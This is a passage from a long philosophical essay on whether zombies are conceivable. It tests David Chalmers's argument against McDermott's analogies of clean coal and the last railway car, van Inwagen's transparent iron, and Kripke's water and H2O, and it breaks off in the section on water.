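# Can a feature be defined out of a concept? Clean coal, the last railway car and the person without experience

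## How a feature is stipulated out of a concept, and why philosophers do it

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human being but has no experience. Experience here means phenomenal consciousness, which a state has when there is something it is like to be in it, as when someone smells coffee or feels the pain of a stubbed toe. Unlike the zombies in films, these zombies behave exactly as people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* notes that some of them spend a lot of time discussing consciousness.

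Almost nobody believes that zombies exist. Philosophers use them to test physicalism, the view that the physical facts determine all the facts, including those about experience. If a perfect physical copy of a person could lack experience, the physical facts would not determine all the facts. That would favour dualism, the view that facts about experience are additional to the physical facts.

Descartes thought that no machine could use language creatively or respond sensibly to whatever situation came up, so on his view a human body without a mind would soon stop passing for a person. A zombie became thinkable only when nineteenth-century scientists began to believe that physics could explain every bodily movement. T. H. Huxley concluded that people are "conscious automata", whose experience is a by-product with no effect on what their bodies do. In 1931 G. F. Stout pointed out that, on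 this view, human bodies would have built the same bridges and held the same arguments about materialism even if nobody had ever experienced anything. Stout thought this incredible and counted it against views like Huxley's. From the 1970s Keith Campbell, Robert Kirk and others used much the same picture to argue against physicalism instead.

They insisted on a complete physical copy because many physicalists allow that something could act like a person, or even have a person's functional organisation, and feel nothing. A copy that lacks some physical ingredient doesn't challenge physicalism, because experience might depend on that ingredient.

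### The argument from zombies

The short version runs: zombies are conceivable; whatever is conceivable is possible; so zombies are possible, and physicalism is false. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, sets it out with more care ("materialism" is his word for physicalism):

1. P and not-Q is conceivable.
2. If P and not-Q is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
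3. If P and not-Q is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

P is the conjunction of all the microphysical truths about the universe, which cover every fundamental feature of every fundamental particle. Q is some truth about experience, such as that someone is conscious. "P and not-Q" then describes a universe with all its particles just as they are but no experience. The claim can also be smaller. If Q is about one person's experience, not-Q is true in an otherwise ordinary world where that person is a zombie, or is replaced by a physical twin whose experience is slightly different.

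Most philosophers accept step 3. Borrowing an image from the logician Saul Kripke, Chalmers says that if there could be a world physically like ours but without our experience, then God still had work to do after settling all the physical facts. Physicalism is a claim about our universe, so a physicalist can allow that some other universe has the same particles plus some non-physical extras. Chalmers therefore requires Q to be a positive truth, one that holds in every universe containing a duplicate of ours. Without that restriction, Q could be the truth that nobody has a certain non-physical sensation, and a universe that merely added the sensation would wrongly count as refuting physicalism.

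To stipulate a feature out of a concept is to declare by definition that a thing lacks the feature while keeping the rest of its description, which we can call the remainder. In the zombie argument, which concerns "P and not-Q", the remainder is P, and the philosopher stipulates not-Q. The world determines what P contains. Nobody has ever written P out, and we know only a small part of it. Whether P is compatible with not-Q depends on what P contains, and stipulating not-Q teaches us nothing about that.

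### What a stipulation can do

People stipulate for different purposes, and success at one is easy to mistake for success at another.

Sometimes philosophers stipulate a feature only to fix what a word means. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke stipulates that an "analytic" statement is one that is true in all possible worlds by virtue of its meaning. He can't be accused of getting the facts wrong, because he is only saying how he will use the word. Anyone may likewise stipulate that "zombie" means a physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. But a word can have a clear meaning even if nothing could possibly fit it. If we define "maxprime" as the largest prime number, the definition is clear, but Euclid proved that there is no such number.

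People also stipulate to say which situation they are talking about, a use that Kripke made respectable in philosophy. Suppose someone says that Nixon might have lost the 1968 election. A philosopher might ask how we could tell which man in that possible world is Nixon, since he may have few of the real Nixon's properties. Kripke thinks this worry rests on a mistaken picture of a possible world as a sort of foreign country, where we can see that a man has red hair but not whether he is Nixon. On his view, we stipulate that we are talking about Nixon, with no need to identify him by observation, and then ask what might have happened to him. Cohen (2008), in the lecture notes *Kripke*, says that a possible world is just a way things might have been, and that nobody can see one through a telescope or reach one by spaceship.

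Someone who argues that zombies are possible is entitled to stipulate which thing she is discussing. She can say "take this very brain, with these very atoms" without first giving a test for recognising the brain in other possible situations. But she cannot stipulate what could be true of it. Kripke also says that nine could not have been even. We are free to stipulate that nine is the number under discussion, but if we go on to stipulate that it is even, we have not described a way things might have been.

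Stipulation causes trouble when someone offers a description as evidence that the situation it describes is coherent. Everyone can agree on what "zombie" means and on which atoms are in question, but still dispute whether the description is coherent. When Chalmers revived the zombie argument in 1996, he called the conceivability of zombies obvious and said that he could find no contradiction in the description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also saw that such an impression is not reliable by itself, and he added five arguments to support it. One of them relies on the claim that nobody could learn what an experience is like from physical information alone.

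### Conceivable at first sight and on full reflection

The argument depends on what "conceivable" means, and Chalmers distinguishes two standards. A statement is conceivable at first sight for a person who, on initial consideration, cannot rule it out a priori, that is, by reasoning and grasp of the concepts, without observation. A statement is ideally conceivable when nobody could rule it out a priori even on ideal reflection. "2+2=5" fails both tests. "There is a flying pig" passes the first and almost certainly the second. The two standards give different results for the denial of a long and difficult theorem. Most people see nothing wrong with the denial, so for them it is conceivable at first sight, but a proof of the theorem rules it out, so it is not ideally conceivable.

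A small puzzle in logic shows how the two come apart. Let A, B, C and D be four statements, each either true or false, and try to make all five of these lines true together:

1. A or B or D
2. A or not-B
3. not-A or C
4. not-A or not-C or D
5. not-D

Any four of the lines can be true at once, but all five cannot. If line 5 is true, D is false, so by line 1 either A or B is true. If B is true, then by line 2 A is also true, so A is true either way. Then C is true by line 3. But if A and C are both true, line 4 holds only if D is true, which contradicts line 5.

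Lines 1 to 4 can be read as the remainder and line 5 as the stipulation. Whoever makes the stipulation removes D from a description and keeps the rest, but D follows from the rest. The stipulation looks harmless because the word D appears in the remainder only as one option among others.

With four letters there are sixteen combinations of true and false to check. Each further letter doubles the number, so three hundred letters give more than 10<sup>90</sup>. Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem, and they know of no method that solves it quickly in every case when each line has three items. So if someone looks over a long description and finds no contradiction, that is weak evidence that it contains none. P is a far longer description than any logic puzzle.

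The puzzle undermines anyone's confidence in asserting the first premise of the zombie argument after only brief thought. It does not show that the zombie description hides a contradiction, and it does not refute the argument as Chalmers intends it, because he means ideal conceivability throughout.

Finding a combination that makes every line true is a better way to show that a set of lines is consistent than looking for a problem and finding none. If we drop line 5, for example, the other four lines all hold when A, C and D are true, which proves that those four are consistent. Chalmers's "positive conceivability" is a similar test. A statement passes if one can imagine a situation in which it is true and go on filling in details without reaching a contradiction. Failing to refute the statement is not enough. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) uses nearly the same test in *The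 Obvious Argument for the Inconceivability of Zombies*, though he disagrees with Chalmers about zombies. By "conceivable" he means "imaginable after thorough reflection", which he takes to be Chalmers's ideal and positive sense, and he grants that one can imagine a zombie at first glance.

The strict standard is needed because a loose standard for "conceivable" makes the first premise easier to accept but the second false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Christopher Hill, who supported the claim that pain and a certain kind of nerve activity have no substantive a priori connection by noting that a person can fully master either concept without the other. By that test, we could also conceive of pi as a fraction of whole numbers, which it cannot be. Similarly, no one has proved or disproved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes,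 so a mathematician can entertain both the conjecture and its denial. Yet, as Kripke argues, whichever is true is necessarily true, so the other is impossible.

The stricter standard also has a drawback, because no one has ever carried out ideal reflection on anything as large as P. When Kripke discusses the idea that a truth "can" be known a priori, he asks for whom this is supposed to be possible: "For God? For the Martians?" He thinks it safer to ask what a particular person knows. Chalmers's definition deliberately sets aside the limits of particular people. This gives the second premise its best chance of being true, but it makes the first premise a prediction about where an unfinished line of reasoning would end. From here on, "conceivable" without qualification has this strict sense.

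### Kinds of possibility

The second premise moves from what reasoning can exclude to what could be so, and "could" has several senses. Logical possibility is the most permissive. A state of affairs is logically possible when its description contains no contradiction, open or hidden, so a pig with wings is logically possible but a married bachelor is not. A state of affairs is naturally possible only if the laws of nature also allow it. An object travelling at a billion metres per second is logically possible but not naturally possible, because under the laws of physics nothing can travel faster than light, which moves at about 300 million metres per second.

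Metaphysical possibility sets our laws of nature aside but respects what things really are. The usual example is water without hydrogen. Reasoning alone cannot exclude it; but if water is in fact H<sub>2</sub>O, then nothing without hydrogen could have been water. (Usage varies here. Some philosophers doubt that logical and metaphysical possibility differ at all.)

The zombie argument depends on zombies being metaphysically possible. A dualist can agree that they are naturally impossible, because she may hold that laws of nature attach experience to brains like ours. So a physicalist who says only that zombies could never turn up in our universe does not contradict her. He has to say that they could not have existed under any laws. He may reject the first premise, arguing that careful reasoning would expose a contradiction in zombies. Or he may grant that they are conceivable and reject the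 second premise, arguing that experience is a physical process and that we could have learned this only by observation.

### How philosophers divide

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, put this choice to professional philosophers in its 2020 survey (*Survey questions*). Of the roughly 1,600 who gave a view, 16.4% accepted or leaned toward the view that zombies are inconceivable, 36.5% toward the view that they are conceivable but not metaphysically possible, and 24.4% toward the view that they are metaphysically possible. Another 22.5% gave some other answer.

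So about six in ten granted the first premise in some sense, and most of those rejected the second. The question did not specify a sense of "conceivable", so some of the 36.5% may have meant only that nothing looks wrong at first. The survey also has the usual weakness of voluntary surveys, since only 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers in the target group completed it.

McDermott belongs with the 16.4%. He wrote in 2013 that almost every philosopher takes zombies to be conceivable, which on these figures was an exaggeration, though he was certainly in a minority. He objects to the method of stipulation. When asked in what sense a zombie lacks experience, the defender answers that it does so by stipulation, and McDermott replies that "it's easier to stipulate something in than to stipulate something out". He compares the zombie to clean coal, which is supposed to be just like ordinary coal except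 that it burns without pollution. If the coal is otherwise ordinary, the pollution comes back when it burns. He also retells an old joke in which one man says that most injuries in train accidents happen in the last car, and another asks why the railway doesn't leave that car off. McDermott thinks that experience comes back in a similar way, and that the concept of a zombie, once someone fills it in, is the concept of a person.

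A removed feature returns, in this sense, when what remains of the concept guarantees it. McDermott's two comparisons involve different kinds of guarantee, since logic ensures that a train of cars has a last one, while chemistry ensures that coal is dirty. He says that the case of experience needs "a subtler line of reasoning" than the train. Testing his objection therefore requires looking at each case separately to see what brings the feature back, starting with the train, where the answer is clearest.

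## The last railway car: a feature that logic puts back

McDermott's railway joke is about Mutt and Jeff, a pair from an old American newspaper comic. Mutt cites the figures on injuries, and Jeff suggests leaving off the last car. McDermott comments only that "stipulating the last car out won't work for obvious logical reasons". He doesn't give the reasons, but spelling them out shows what it takes to prove that a removed feature must return.

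### Why there is always a last car

Suppose a train has five cars, A to E, with A coupled to the engine and E at the back. If the railway uncouples E, D becomes the last car. If it keeps removing the last car, the last car becomes C, then B, then A, which is both first and last. Jeff's plan gets rid of the last car only when the railway removes A too, which leaves no cars at all.

"The last car" describes a position, so it applies to whichever car in the train has no other car behind it. Jeff talks as if the phrase were the name of a particular vehicle.

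We can prove that every ordinary train has such a car. Suppose we start at any car and keep moving to the car behind it. Each step takes us further back, so we never return to a car we have already visited. Since the train has a finite number of cars, we must eventually stop, and we can stop only at a car with no car behind it, which is the last one.

The proof relies on three facts: there is at least one car, the number of cars is finite, and the cars stand in a line. A train that stretched back forever would have no last car, just as there is no last whole number. A toy train whose five cars were coupled in a ring would have no last car either, because every car would have another behind it. So "a train without a last car" is a contradiction only when the remainder includes a finite line of cars. The remainder may also include the colour of the cars, their weight and the names of everyone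 on board, but the proof does not use them.

### The car, its position and the danger

Being last is the feature, and car E is its bearer, the thing that has it. Car E is easy to remove, but D then becomes the last car. Removing the feature itself would require a finite line of cars with no last car, which is impossible.

English sentences often leave this difference unclear. "The last car might not have been last" is true if it means that the railway might have coupled car E in the middle of the train, but false if it means that a train might have had a last car that was not its last car. Similarly, in Kripke's example, Nixon won the 1968 election and might have lost it, although no election could have had a winner who lost.

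The joke therefore differs from the zombie argument in one respect. Jeff wants to remove a part of the train, whereas someone who describes a zombie leaves every atom of the person in place and stipulates only that a feature is absent. The closest railway equivalent would be a train with cars A to E coupled in a line, nothing behind E, and no last car. Nobody could produce such a train, whereas a railway could carry out Jeff's proposal, though it would not do what he hopes.

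Jeff wants fewer people to get hurt, whichever car is last, and we can't tell by logic alone whether his plan would achieve that. Suppose car E's passengers kept getting injured because it had a rotten frame. Leaving it off would then be a good idea, even though D would become the last car. The plan fails only if the danger comes from being at the end of the train.

There are reasons to think that some of it does. In July 1853, Scientific American's *The Safest Seat in a Car* reprinted the *Railroad Journal*'s answer to where on a train a passenger is safest. If another train runs into the back of a slow or standing one, the last car takes the first shock. The last car can also leave the track more easily at a broken rail, because nothing draws it back into line. Both reasons would apply to D once E was gone.

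But the *Railroad Journal* would not have accepted Mutt's statistic. It judged the front car the most dangerous and the last car probably the second most dangerous, with the safest seat near the middle of the second-to-last car. On that ranking, taking off the last car would make the safest car the new last car, and so probably the second most dangerous. The editor of *Scientific American* called the *Journal*'s answer the only rational one, but asked how every passenger could have a seat in the central car. They can't, for much the same reason that Jeff's plan fails, because the railway can choose which car goes in a given position but can't put all of them there.

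When the railway uncouples E, a last car and the danger to its passengers both return, but for different reasons. D must be last, whatever the laws of nature are. Whether D's passengers are now in more danger depends on how trains collide and derail, so it is a matter of natural law, as with clean coal.

### Egypt's empty carriages

A railway can also keep the last carriage but take the passengers out of it. On 25 August 2021, Sputnik Mundo's *Descubre por qué el último vagón de todos los trenes en Egipto* reported that Egypt's Ministry of Transport had ordered that the last carriage of every train carry only luggage, hoping to reduce casualties in collisions. Dabbous's *Here's Why Every Train in Egypt Will Need to Keep Their Last Car Empty*, on the lifestyle site SceneNow, gave the same account.

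Dabbous's article is undated, and its wording matches the Spanish report so closely that the two probably share a source. They should count as one report. Neither quotes an official or identifies a written order. They are fair evidence that the ministry announced such a rule, but we can learn little from them about whether the railways followed it.

The danger was real. In March 2021, according to Egyptian Streets' *End of the Line* (2021), a train ran into the back of a crowded one that had been standing for fifteen minutes near the town of Tahta. Neither report of the rule connects it with that crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trains collide in Egypt, killing 7 and injuring more than 100* (2026) describes a later collision south of Cairo, in which a train hit the last carriage of a stationary one. A local resident said that some passengers had died trapped in one of the stationary train's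 carriages, but the newspaper does not say which carriage, or whether the last one was carrying passengers, so it is unclear what became of the rule.

The rule makes sense as a plan whether or not anyone followed it. On a five-carriage train, E is still the last carriage and still takes the first shock if another train hits the back, but it carries only suitcases. The ministry kept both the bearer and the feature and removed the passengers, whose presence had made the feature matter.

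Even here, there is still a last carriage with passengers in it, which is now D. Logic guarantees that there will be one as long as anyone travels by train. Mutt might even find that most injuries now occur in D. But its passengers have a luggage carriage between them and a train coming from behind, so they need not be as badly off as the people who used to sit in E, and the total number of injuries could still fall.

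Someone who describes a zombie can't use the ministry's solution, because she is trying to remove experience itself rather than keep it and make it harmless or unimportant. She leaves in place everything the person does, including the wincing and complaining.

### The smallest uninteresting number

A well-known puzzle about numbers has a similar form. The mathematician G. H. Hardy once told his colleague Srinivasa Ramanujan that he had come in a taxi with a rather dull number, 1729. Ramanujan answered that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³).

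Perhaps every positive whole number is interesting. If some were not, there would be a smallest uninteresting number, because any non-empty collection of positive whole numbers has a smallest member. But being the smallest uninteresting number would make it interesting. We defined the collection to exclude interesting numbers, yet it would contain one. This is a contradiction, so there are no uninteresting numbers.

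The part of this argument about order is as strict as the argument about trains. It holds even for an infinite collection of positive whole numbers, because counting down from any of them ends after finitely many steps. But logic does not require the smallest uninteresting number to be interesting. Someone could call being the smallest a rather boring distinction without contradicting herself.

Even if we let the distinction count, the word "interesting" changes its meaning partway through the argument. Suppose a reference book lists every number its editor finds interesting. Some number is the smallest one missing from the first edition. The editor may find that fact interesting and add the number to the second edition, but it was still missing from the first. The second edition will have a different smallest missing number. There is no contradiction once we say which edition we mean.

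More precise words do not always prevent this. Bertrand Russell published a puzzle, which he credited to the Oxford librarian G. G. Berry, about "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters". Such a number must exist, because there are infinitely many positive integers but only finitely many phrases of under sixty letters. But the quoted phrase has only fifty-seven letters, and it seems to define that number. "Definable" sounds more exact than "interesting", but we still have to say which language the definitions may use and whether that language may contain the word "definable".

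In the train example, "last" means "with no car behind it" whether the train has five cars or two. An argument that experience returns must also keep the meaning of "experience" fixed. If the word means one thing when the philosopher stipulates experience out and something else when the argument brings it back, the feature that returned is not the one she removed.

### What a proof about experience would need

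Anyone who understands the description of the train can prove, without looking at a railway, that the train has the supposedly missing feature. To meet that high standard for experience, someone would have to derive Q, the truth about experience, from P, the physical truths, by a priori steps alone. Such a proof would refute the first premise of the zombie argument.

One objection is that P is written in the language of physics and never mentions experience. This does create a gap, because formal logic alone cannot derive that someone has experience from a consistent set of sentences that contains no word for experience. We could interpret "has experience" as applying to nothing, and every sentence in the set would remain true.

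But the train has the same gap. Suppose we describe it as "B is behind A, C is behind B, D is behind C, E is behind D, and there are no other cars". The word "last" does not appear, but we can still conclude that E is last, because "last" means "with no car behind it" and we can work out from the description that no car is behind E. So the absence of the word "experience" from P does not show that zombies are conceivable. To prove that P entails experience, we would need a definition or some other a priori truth that connects experience with what P describes.

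One candidate defines "pain" by what the state does, for example as a state that bodily damage causes, that grabs one's attention and that makes one want it to stop. On this definition, if P guaranteed that somebody had such a state, it would also guarantee that somebody was in pain, much as five cars in a line guarantee a last one. Anyone who thinks that zombies are conceivable will reject the definition, on the grounds that we can know everything a state does and still sensibly ask whether it hurts. But someone who agrees that E is in the train and has no car behind it, and still wonders whether it is the last car, hasn't understood the word "last".

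The length of P may be less of an obstacle than it seems. The proof about the train used three facts and ignored the rest, and a proof about experience might likewise need only a small part of P, such as how the parts of a brain affect one another. Showing that no such proof exists would be much harder, because we could not safely ignore anything in P.

McDermott does not claim that the joke provides the missing link. He asks for subtler reasoning about experience and moves straight on to another analogy, which he considers more faithful than the train. The joke illustrates the result he hopes to reach but gives us no reason to expect that he will reach it. A reader can see at once what is wrong with Jeff's plan and still think that zombies are conceivable, because she may doubt that any definition captures "experience" the way "with no car behind it" captures "last".

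## Clean coal: a feature that the laws of nature put back

McDermott's clean coal burns without any "icky air pollutants", but he says that "nature will supply what you've tried to leave out". Logic alone guarantees that a train has a last car, but to find out whether the pollution comes back, we have to know what coal contains and what happens when it burns.

### What a tonne of coal gives off

Coal varies in composition, so this section uses the example of a tonne that is 70% carbon and 2% sulphur by weight. The rest is hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen, water and minerals that end up as ash.

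When carbon burns completely, each carbon atom joins two oxygen atoms to form carbon dioxide, and 12 grams of carbon yield 44 grams of the gas. The tonne of coal contains 700 kg of carbon, so it yields 700 × 44/12, or about 2,570 kg. The gas weighs far more than the coal because most of its mass is oxygen from the air. Similarly, 32 grams of sulphur yield 64 grams of sulphur dioxide, so the 20 kg of sulphur in the tonne yields 40 kg.

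"Icky" suits sulphur dioxide, which has a sharp smell, irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. Carbon dioxide has no smell or colour, and we count it as a pollutant because it warms the climate.

Much of the sulphur is an impurity. Some of it sits in the coal as grains of pyrite, a compound of iron and sulphur, and a plant can crush the coal and wash many of the grains out. The rest is part of the coal's molecules and is harder to remove, but coal without any sulphur would still be coal and would burn just as well. Someone who defines clean coal as free of sulphur is describing a slightly cleaner version of the coal that mines already sell.

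Carbon is an essential part of coal. If we took out all 700 kg of it, we would have damp ash and some gases, which nobody would call coal. Hydrogen supplies some of coal's heat, but most of it comes from carbon combining with oxygen, so we can't get that heat without making carbon dioxide.

People who disagree about zombies disagree about whether experience is more like the sulphur or the carbon dioxide. Huxley thought that experience has no effect on what bodies do. On his view it is rather like the sulphur, because the brain would run just as well without it. McDermott needs it to be like the carbon dioxide, which comes from the same burning that produces the heat.

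### Catching the gas

Engineers who talk about clean coal usually mean carbon capture. The coal burns exactly as before, but equipment at the power station separates the carbon dioxide from the other gases in the chimney, compresses it and pipes it away to be stored underground.

Running the equipment also takes energy. Suppose, for illustration, that it catches 90% of the gas and uses a fifth of the station's electricity. To sell as much electricity as before, the station must burn 1.25 tonnes of coal for every tonne it used to burn. It then makes more carbon dioxide than it did without the equipment, about 3.2 tonnes instead of 2.6, although far less reaches the air, only about 0.3 tonnes.

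The laws of chemistry guarantee that burning coal makes carbon dioxide, but not that the gas reaches the air, because something may block it. A few philosophers have wondered whether something could also block experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Leuenberger, on which a physicalist could accept that some worlds are physically just like ours but contain non-physical "blockers" that stop brains from producing experience. A filter can catch carbon dioxide only because the gas and the coal are different things. The entry objects that the proposal doesn't fit the view that a conscious state simply is a physical state, because then nothing could block the conscious state and leave the physical one in place.

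### Does clean coal break only our laws?

Someone who thinks zombies are conceivable can accept this chemistry but deny that it helps McDermott. Reasoning alone does not rule out a world in which coal burns, the boiler heats up, and all the carbon dioxide vanishes as it forms. Such a world would break the law that matter doesn't disappear, but scientists had to learn that law by weighing things. Clean coal is therefore conceivable, and impossible only under laws like ours.

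Dualists already grant that zombies would break laws of nature. If zombies are like clean coal, they are conceivable, and the comparison supports the first premise of the argument McDermott wants to block.

McDermott says that philosophers tend to put zombies in other universes, which have our physical laws "except for whatever it is that makes experience happen in this world", and that this lets them call zombies naturally impossible but conceivable. He doesn't explain how the coal example answers this position, and the example doesn't show that zombies are inconceivable.

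Clean coal and the zombie world require us to give up different laws. There is no separate law of pollution that we could delete while leaving the rest of chemistry alone, so to get clean coal we must interfere with the laws that make coal burn, or add a miracle at the chimney. The zombie world keeps every physical law and lacks only the extra laws that, according to dualists, connect brains with experience. If we add the laws of physics and chemistry to the remainder, the pollution follows by calculation, as it did for our tonne. Experience would follow in the same way only if the workings that produce speech and movement also produce experience, without any extra laws. Physicalists believe this and dualists deny it, and the coal case doesn't support either view.

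McDermott's side would be better off if the laws of nature were harder to remove than this objection assumes. Some philosophers think they are.

### Transparent iron

Peter van Inwagen asks whether there could be a three-inch-thick sheet of solid iron that lets visible light through. In a 1998 passage that Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri quote in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, he imagines a scientist who accepts a Nobel Prize for creating transparent iron and holds up something that looks like a chunk of glass. Van Inwagen denies that imagining this scene amounts to imagining a world with transparent iron. According to the blog post *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021), the scene fits other stories equally well, such as the scientists staging a joke or conspiring to fool the public.

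Van Inwagen says that to imagine transparent iron properly, we would need the sort of detail that physicists need when they try to explain superconductivity. Iron is opaque because some of its electrons move freely through the metal and reflect or absorb visible light. In a transparent sheet, the electrons would have to respond to light more like those in glass, while the atoms still formed solid iron. Someone who pictures the ceremony hasn't asked whether anything could meet both conditions.

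Van Inwagen took much of this caution from Seddon's *Logical Possibility* (1972). According to *Van Inwagen's Nod to John Seddon* (2021), a post on the same blog, Seddon argued that the features of natural things depend on one another so closely that we can seldom change one and keep the rest. One example, which Fischer and Leon work through in *The Modal-Knowno Problem*, is an iron bar that floats in water. The bar would need a much lower density, so either its atoms or the spacing between them would have to change. But iron is the element with 26 protons in each atom, so different atoms would not be iron.

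The remaining option is to space the atoms further apart. Solid iron is nearly eight times as dense as water, so to match water's density each atom would need nearly eight times as much room, and neighbouring atoms would be about twice as far apart. At that distance they would no longer hold together as a metal.

The blog post concludes that floating iron is impossible. Fischer and Leon conclude only that details like these take away our reason for thinking it possible. Theirs is the better conclusion, because the calculation assumes our laws of nature. If someone objects that the laws could have been different, Fischer and Leon ask how we know that. If the answer is that different laws are conceivable, the same doubt applies to those laws. And if all the laws were different, it is unclear whether anything in such a world would still be iron.

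Van Inwagen includes "the laws of physics could have been different" among the claims that we can't know to be true. In a passage quoted in the Finnish paper *Empiiriset elementit modaaliepistemologiassa*, he concedes that perhaps someone who tries to imagine transparent iron may let Planck's constant and the strength of electromagnetism vary. That would not make the task easier, since both constants affect how electrons behave in every atom, and the imaginer would have to work out again whether iron could exist at all.

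The objection about clean coal shows that logic does not exclude clean coal. If van Inwagen is right, this does not make clean coal possible in any sense. The post *Pseudo-possibility* (2006) quotes him as saying that "there is no such thing as logical possibility", because logic can rule things out but can't establish that anything could be so. He compares logic to a map that marks some islands as uninhabitable but may not mark every uninhabitable one. We can trust the map about the marked islands, but we would be foolish to settle on an island just because it is unmarked.

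### Have we really imagined a zombie?

Suppose someone pictures a man who stubs his toe, winces and says that it hurts, and then adds that the man feels nothing. This picture has about as little detail as the one of the Nobel ceremony. It would equally fit a good actor and an ordinary man who is in pain but has been wrongly described as feeling nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument from Daniel Stoljar, who points out that the zombie argument assumes we know all the relevant physical facts. We probably don't, in which case we can't yet conceive of a zombie properly.

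Fischer and Leon show in another way why a picture isn't enough. Their "modal-knowno" is someone who knows that a certain thing, such as a zombie, is impossible. We seem able to imagine a person who knows that zombies are impossible about as easily as we can imagine a zombie. But they can't both be possible, since nobody can know something false. A defender of zombies may fairly reply that we have imagined only a person who *believes* that zombies are impossible, and may be wrong. But perhaps she has likewise imagined only a person whom she believes to be a zombie.

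*Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* objects that van Inwagen's demand for detail would undermine everyday claims too. He accepts that his table could have been two feet to the left, although nobody works out the physics of a table before agreeing to that. Fischer and Leon suggest that we know furniture could stand elsewhere because we have moved furniture before, but nobody has any such experience with zombies. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri also reject van Inwagen's argument as it stands, because it assumes that we learn what is possible by imagining whole possible worlds. But they defend a weaker claim, which they think is enough to support his advice about method.

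So there is a good case for caution, but it applies to both sides. The *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* illustrates this with two arguments. In one, a dualist says that she could have existed without anything material existing, that whatever is immaterial is essentially immaterial, and that she is therefore not a material thing. In the other, a materialist says that he could have existed without anything *im*material existing, that whatever is material is essentially material, and that he is therefore a material thing. Van Inwagen thinks that we have no way of knowing either opening premise. A physicalist who shares his doubts can resist the claim that zombies are possible, but can't go on to say that they are impossible. McDermott wants to go further and show that they are not even conceivable.

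With iron, we also know which details are missing and why they matter. Fischer and Leon raise their doubt only where we have reason to think that the missing details bear on the question. A dualist will say that for zombies they don't. More neuroscience would tell her more about what each part of the brain does, but she expects that she could always still ask whether any experience accompanies it. For a zombie to be like transparent iron, experience must depend on the physical details in such a way that someone who understood them all would see that it couldn't be missing. We have examples of such dependence for the colour and density of metals, but none for experience.

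### Powers that belong to what a thing is

Van Inwagen says that we don't know whether the laws could have been different. Causal essentialists go further and hold that a property's causal powers are part of what the property is. Two electrons repel each other because both have negative charge. Many philosophers think that the same charge could have made them attract each other if the laws had been different. A causal essentialist replies that a property which did that would not be negative charge. On this view, the laws could not have been different while the properties stayed the same, because the laws only describe what things with those properties do.

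If that is right, anything that burned without producing carbon dioxide would not be carbon, so clean coal is impossible under any laws of nature. Chemists still had to discover this, because reasoning alone does not reveal what powers carbon has.

In *Powers and the Mind–Body Problem*, Aranyosi (2010) uses this view against the zombie argument. He counts both the power to cause certain things and the power to result from certain things as essential to a property. Suppose a woman stubs her toe and the pain makes her shout. Her zombie twin also shouts, but not because of pain. If resulting from pain is one of the essential powers of that kind of behaviour, the twin's behaviour is of a different kind, so the twin isn't an exact copy of the woman.

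Suppose instead that Huxley was right and the pain has no effects. The injury still causes the pain. In the twin, what looks like the same injury causes no pain, so it lacks a power essential to the original injury, and again the twin isn't an exact copy. Aranyosi concludes that zombies are impossible whether or not experience has effects, provided that it has a physical cause or effect.

This improves on the coal example, because it gives a reason why the dualist can't just delete the laws that connect brains with experience. But the argument works only if *every* power is essential. A dualist might agree that a nerve cell's power to pass on a signal is part of what its physical properties are, but deny this of its power to produce pain, which she attributes to a separate law. The essentialist will object that she has no good reason to treat that one power differently. She will reply that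 pain is unlike anything else nerve cells produce. They are then arguing about experience again, and they can't settle that dispute with the general theory of powers.

Aranyosi accepts that no amount of reasoning would rule zombies out, since we learn about essential powers by observation. He suggests that people who try to conceive of zombies are conceiving of a world with all the physical regularities of ours but with some or all of the causation missing. He calls it a mirror image of our world in a broken mirror. He therefore rejects the step from conceiving of zombies to the falsity of physicalism, but does not dispute the first premise, that zombies are conceivable, which McDermott attacks.

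### Powers that are also qualities

The powerful-qualities view, another theory of properties, may offer a shorter argument that a zombie would have experience. It holds that a thing's powers (what it can do) are the same as its qualities (what it is like in itself), though philosophers often contrast the two. A ball's roundness, for example, is both its shape and its power to roll, so nobody could make a ball with that power but without the shape. Similarly, a zombie would have all the powers of a person's brain, so it must also have all the qualities. If experience consists of those qualities, the zombie has experience.

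The powerful-qualities view helps the physicalist only if the qualities we feel are among the brain's physical qualities or are made up of them. A ball's shape is a quality, but there is nothing it is like to be round. So even if every power in the brain is also a quality, those qualities might all be unfelt. The argument looks stronger than it is if we assume that the physical consists only of powers and experience only of qualities, because then "no powers without qualities" sounds like "no brain without experience". A dualist need not accept this division. She can allow that physical things have qualities and still hold that the qualities of experience are additional.

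Even if one of these theories succeeded, it would bring experience back in an odd way for a physicalist. Burning coal produces carbon dioxide, which engineers can capture because it is separate from the coal. If experience came back to the zombie the way pollution comes back to clean coal, it would be something further that brains could not fail to produce. There would be no zombies, but experience would look more like Huxley's by-product than like a physical process in the brain. Physicalists who think that experience *is* such a process need a case in which the feature and the remainder turn out to be the same thing.

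## Water without H2O: a feature put back by what the thing turns out to be

People had words for water for thousands of years before chemists found, in the late eighteenth century, that it is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. So someone who stipulates a glass of water without H<sub>2</sub>O doesn't contradict any definition. But if Kripke is right that water is necessarily H<sub>2</sub>O, nothing could fit her description.

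### A discovery that could not have gone otherwise

Kripke distinguishes how we know a truth from whether it could have been false. He thinks we confuse the two when we assume that anything we had to learn by observation could have been otherwise. His argument depends on how names work.

Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals, but somebody else might have done so first. In that case "the inventor of bifocals" would have applied to that other person. The name "Franklin" doesn't shift in this way, any more than "Nixon" does when we say that Nixon might have lost. Kripke calls a term that picks out the same thing in every possible situation a rigid designator, and he thinks that words for natural substances, such as "water" and "gold", are rigid too. The argument about water then runs:

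1. "Water" picks out a certain substance, and it picks out the same substance when we talk about what might have been.
2. "H<sub>2</sub>O" does the same.
3. Chemists discovered that the two terms pick out one substance.
4. Nothing could have been a different thing from itself.
5. So there could not have been water that was not H<sub>2</sub>O.

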